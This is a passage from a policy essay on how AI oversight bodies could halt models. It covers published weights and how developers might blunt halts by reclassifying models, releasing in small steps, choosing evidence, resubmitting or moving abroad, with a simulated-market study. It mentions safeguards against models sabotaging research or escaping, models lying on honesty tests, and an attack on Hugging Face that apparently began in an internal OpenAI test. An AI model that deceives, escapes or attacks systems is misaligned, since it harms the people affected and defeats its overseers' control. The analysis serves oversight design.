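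A model with published weights is much harder to halt. Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept sharing and modifying them. After the leak, an overseer's order for Meta to stop distributing LLaMA would have had almost no effect.

It is hard to prove that people ordered to delete their copies of a model have done so. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models it had built with customers' pictures. Because weights are easy to copy and hard for an outsider to trace, the commission had to rely largely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. That may be enough for one identifiable company, but it won't work for thousands of unidentified people who downloaded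 a model.

This kind of repair also can't be enforced on downloaded copies of a model. Anthropic fixed Fable 5 with a classifier that runs alongside the model on computers the company controls, but people who run a model on their own machines can leave such a filter out. One model that matched Fable 5's results on Amazon's tasks was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which generally publishes its models' weights. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic block the technique, but it had no comparable way to make everyone with a copy of Kimi block it.

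A halt can still reach most users of a published model. Large models need expensive chips, so many people use them through cloud companies, which an overseer can order to stop serving them. Suppose Heron's weights are public, a million people use it through cloud companies, and 2,000 run their own copies. An order to the cloud companies would cut off 99.8% of users. But criminals who wanted to break into hospitals would have the strongest reason to run their own copies.

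## How developers could avoid or blunt a halt

A halt wouldn't stop criminals who have their own copies of Heron. Heron's developer could also weaken a halt while still selling the model, often without breaking any law. It might argue that the review doesn't cover Heron, or sign up so many customers that nobody dares to switch it off. Most of these tactics look like ordinary business decisions, so it is hard to tell when a developer is using them to weaken a halt.

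### Deciding that the rule doesn't apply

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. It argued that the cars weren't legally autonomous because a person sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. The argument failed because California decided what counted as an autonomous car, and the state revoked the cars' registrations a week after the tests began.

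AI developers have more say over such categories because they write many of them. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, on the grounds that the rule didn't apply to coding models. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

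The threat of a halt gives developers a stronger incentive to put a model in a safer category. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. One of its reasons, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that the old policy rewarded the company for not declaring that a model had reached a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

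### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The first prominent dispute under the law began that February, when OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The company's *Preparedness Framework* appeared to require special safeguards before staff used such a model internally, in case the model tried to sabotage research or escape. OpenAI monitored internal use only after the fact. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) concedes that this monitoring would have been inadequate if the framework had required those safeguards.

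The Midas Project, whose findings Gallagher describes, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. But OpenAI had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and saw no ambiguity.

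OpenAI's conduct is consistent with both honest disagreement and gaming. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, so it could have chosen a lower rating and avoided the dispute. It also pointed out the ambiguity itself. But it resolved the ambiguity in its own favour in the same document that announced the model, and its interpretation depended on an ability it couldn't measure well.

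An overseer could reduce such disputes by requiring developers to ask before release whenever they think a safeguard doesn't apply. A developer that was genuinely unsure would lose little by asking early. OpenAI told Nolan that its own Safety Advisory Group had backed its judgment about the model's autonomy. But Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

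California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties, and promised in it to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini reported that by mid-September OpenAI had not published these tiers for any major model released since the framework came out, and the Midas Project counted at least three violations that year. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. When California sued in November over the summer's hacks, on the front of the complaint the attorney general cited laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

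SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If that were the only penalty, a developer that cared only about money would never spend more than $1 million to avoid a violation, even if it was certain to be caught. Heron's repair would cost $50 million, so the threat of a halt would be much more persuasive than a fine of this size.

### Releasing a model in small steps

Suppose suspending Heron would do the overseer 3 units of harm, and the developer makes five updates that each add 1 unit of danger. An overseer that judges each update separately will never suspend Heron. If it instead compares each version with the last one it fully reviewed, it will suspend Heron at the fourth update, when the added danger reaches 4 units. A halt-only body can make this comparison by itself, provided somebody tells it about every update.

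SB 53 requires a new public report whenever a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" version of a leading model, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Developers could dispute what counts as substantial. On 12 February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, described in Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* as a "specialized reasoning mode". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing risk evaluations applied. But the upgrade scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%, and Google had promised evaluations after any "material increase in performance".

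A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls its most advanced model for complex tasks. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on the new model. The higher score alone doesn't prove this, because longer reasoning can also raise scores. Google also said it had done additional safety evaluations before the launch. If so, the upgrade may have been safe, but outsiders had only the older model's evaluation to go by.

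Releasing a model in stages can also make it safer. OpenAI required people who often used GPT-5.3-Codex for riskier security work to verify their identity, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of defenders. When a developer gives the same model to more people at each stage, it can find faults and stop while few people depend on the model and a halt would still cause little disruption. An overseer should be more suspicious when the model itself changes at each stage and the developer treats every change as too small to review.

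### Winning customers before the review

Once hospitals depended on Heron, its overseer would allow a model that it would have blocked at launch. A developer therefore benefits from signing up customers quickly, before anyone reviews its model. Companies want customers anyway, so it would be hard to prove that a developer had sought them to escape a halt.

Uber's experience in London shows how customers can help a company resist a halt. In September 2017 the city's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence. About 3.5 million people in London used the service, and more than 850,000 people signed a petition against the decision. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and nine months later a court gave it a 15-month licence. By then the company had changed how it was run, so the refusal had some effect even though Uber never had to stop.

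An overseer that can block a model before release can insist on reviewing it before it has any customers. After launch, the overseer could suspend new sign-ups, which would keep dependence on the model from growing without cutting anyone off. But capping the number of users during a trial, or making the developer help hospitals prepare a substitute, would require the power to set conditions.

### Choosing what evidence the body sees

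Suppose Heron has a serious fault, and each of four independent tests has a 50% chance of finding it. An overseer that sees all four results has a 94% chance of learning about the fault. But there is also a 94% chance that at least one test will miss it, so a developer that can choose a single result to show will almost always have a reassuring one.

A halt-only body can refuse to approve a model until it sees every test result, much as the FDA can stop a trial because the sponsor has supplied too little information. This works if the body knows which tests the developer ran. Withholding approval doesn't help against a false report like those FirstEnergy gave the nuclear regulator, unless someone can inspect the developer's records and computers.

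Even with a legal power to demand information, getting it can be slow. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. Less than two months later it sued, complaining among other things that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas inadequately.

Employees can fill some of the gaps. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers. Otherwise, companies mostly choose their own safety practices under the law, and the government can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, recommends that California strengthen its capacity to assess models and make sure it receives enough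 information about serious incidents.

### Withdrawing and resubmitting

A developer that expects a refusal can withdraw its model from review and try again later. Withdrawing before a clinical hold doesn't in itself count against a drug sponsor. If an overseer has a 20% chance of missing Heron's fault at each review, and each review starts afresh, a developer that submits the unchanged model up to three times has a 49% chance of getting it through.

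An overseer wants developers to resubmit a halted system once they have fixed the fault. To distinguish these resubmissions from ones that leave the fault in place, the overseer can keep the earlier file and ask what has changed since the last attempt. A body with only a halt power can do this.

A company can also gain time by resubmitting an application. PacifiCorp, which ran dams on the Klamath River, needed California and Oregon to certify that the dams met water standards before it could get a new federal licence. The states had one year to decide. With their agreement, PacifiCorp withdrew and resubmitted its request every year to restart the one-year period. Its old licence had expired in 2006, but the dams kept running under the same terms on annual extensions. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that the states had lost their right to object by agreeing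 to this.

PacifiCorp benefited from the delay because its dams could run in the meantime, but a developer that can't release Heron until the review ends gains nothing by restarting the review period.

### Moving where the halt doesn't reach

A developer barred from releasing a model may still use it to write code and do research. Suppose a halt would cost Heron's developer $500 million in sales, but the company could gain $200 million by using the model internally. The halt would then cost it only $300 million, so it would pay for the $50 million repair only if it thought the chance of a halt was above 17%. Without internal use, the threshold would be 10%.

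Internal use can be dangerous too. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models, but includes them in the versions it releases. The state said that the attack on Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's internal tests, didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Large developers must regularly send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, but that requirement doesn't let the state stop the use. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

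A developer can weaken a halt that applies in only one place by moving elsewhere. When California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars in 2016, Uber moved them to Arizona the next day. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian there, and Arizona suspended the tests. An AI developer might move its research to a country with weaker rules and serve its customers from there. A government can keep the model out of its own market, but it would need other governments' help to stop the research. A body whose authority comes from a contract with the company may have an advantage, because the contract can cover the company's work everywhere.

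A developer could also publish a model's weights before the overseer objects. Developers have many ordinary reasons to publish weights, so their motives would be hard to prove. Requiring developers to get approval before publishing would prevent this.

### How an unused model can change a regulator's choice

If the overseer accepted weaker safeguards to discourage a developer from publishing Heron's weights, the developer might benefit from having that option without ever using it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports a related effect in simulated markets where AI models bargain on people's behalf.

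Two traders each choose a model to represent them. A regulator sets the rules, such as how many rounds of bargaining they get and whether their models can exchange messages. It works out which models the traders would choose under each set of rules, then picks the rules with the fairest or most efficient outcome. The payoffs came from about 80,000 recorded games between 13 language models. Shapira and colleagues took every group of two or more of these models and added each missing model in turn, which gave 53,079 comparisons for each combination of game type and regulator's goal.

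In one example, four models are available, Alice earns 0.49 and Bob earns 0.50, and the outcome has a fairness score of 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model, E. Under the existing rules she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to different rules, which bring fairness to 0.990. Under these rules Alice earns 0.52 and Bob earns 0.46, so Alice gains from releasing E even though neither of them uses it.

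Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. It accounted for up to about 30% of the cases in which a release helped one trader and hurt the other.

Letting the regulator ban one model made the effect more common. The share rose from 25% to 41% in bargaining games where the regulator wanted fairness, and from 18% to 36% in persuasion games where it wanted efficiency. In the example, the regulator could ban E and return to the old rules. The problem arises when it would rather use its only ban on another model. In the bargaining games, the regulator had eight sets of rules to choose from. The option to ban one of five models or none raises this to 48 combinations, so a new model has more ways to change which choice is best. The effect eventually became less common as the regulator could ban more models.

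With the extra power, an unused model more often benefited one trader at the other's expense. The outcome was no worse by the regulator's own measure, because the regulator could always choose not to use the ban.

These percentages are not forecasts for AI oversight. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the simulated regulator knows every payoff and adjusts its rules perfectly. Its goals concern how traders divide money or whether they make worthwhile deals, not whether a model is dangerous. The simulation also doesn't cover developers that plan their releases to influence the regulator. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the effect in a real market. Their most useful finding for a halt-only body is that a developer may benefit when a regulator reacts to what the developer might do.

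### What a halt-only body could do by itself

An oversight body is strongest when developers must wait for its approval and it decides which models need approval. It can then reject a classification that suits the developer, compare a new version with an old one, and refuse a model resubmitted unchanged. It can also bargain for powers it lacks, for example by withholding approval until the developer lets inspectors in or promises to report every later update.

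The threat works only if the developer believes it, though, and the body loses much of this leverage once the model is on sale. A developer that had agreed to inspections could then refuse them, and the body would have to choose between ordering a recall and waiting to block the next model.

Refusing approval is least useful for a model that the developer doesn't plan to release. An oversight body could have responded to the Hugging Face attack by blocking OpenAI's next launch, which might have made the company more careful afterwards. Stopping the attack itself would have required someone watching the tests with the authority to end them.
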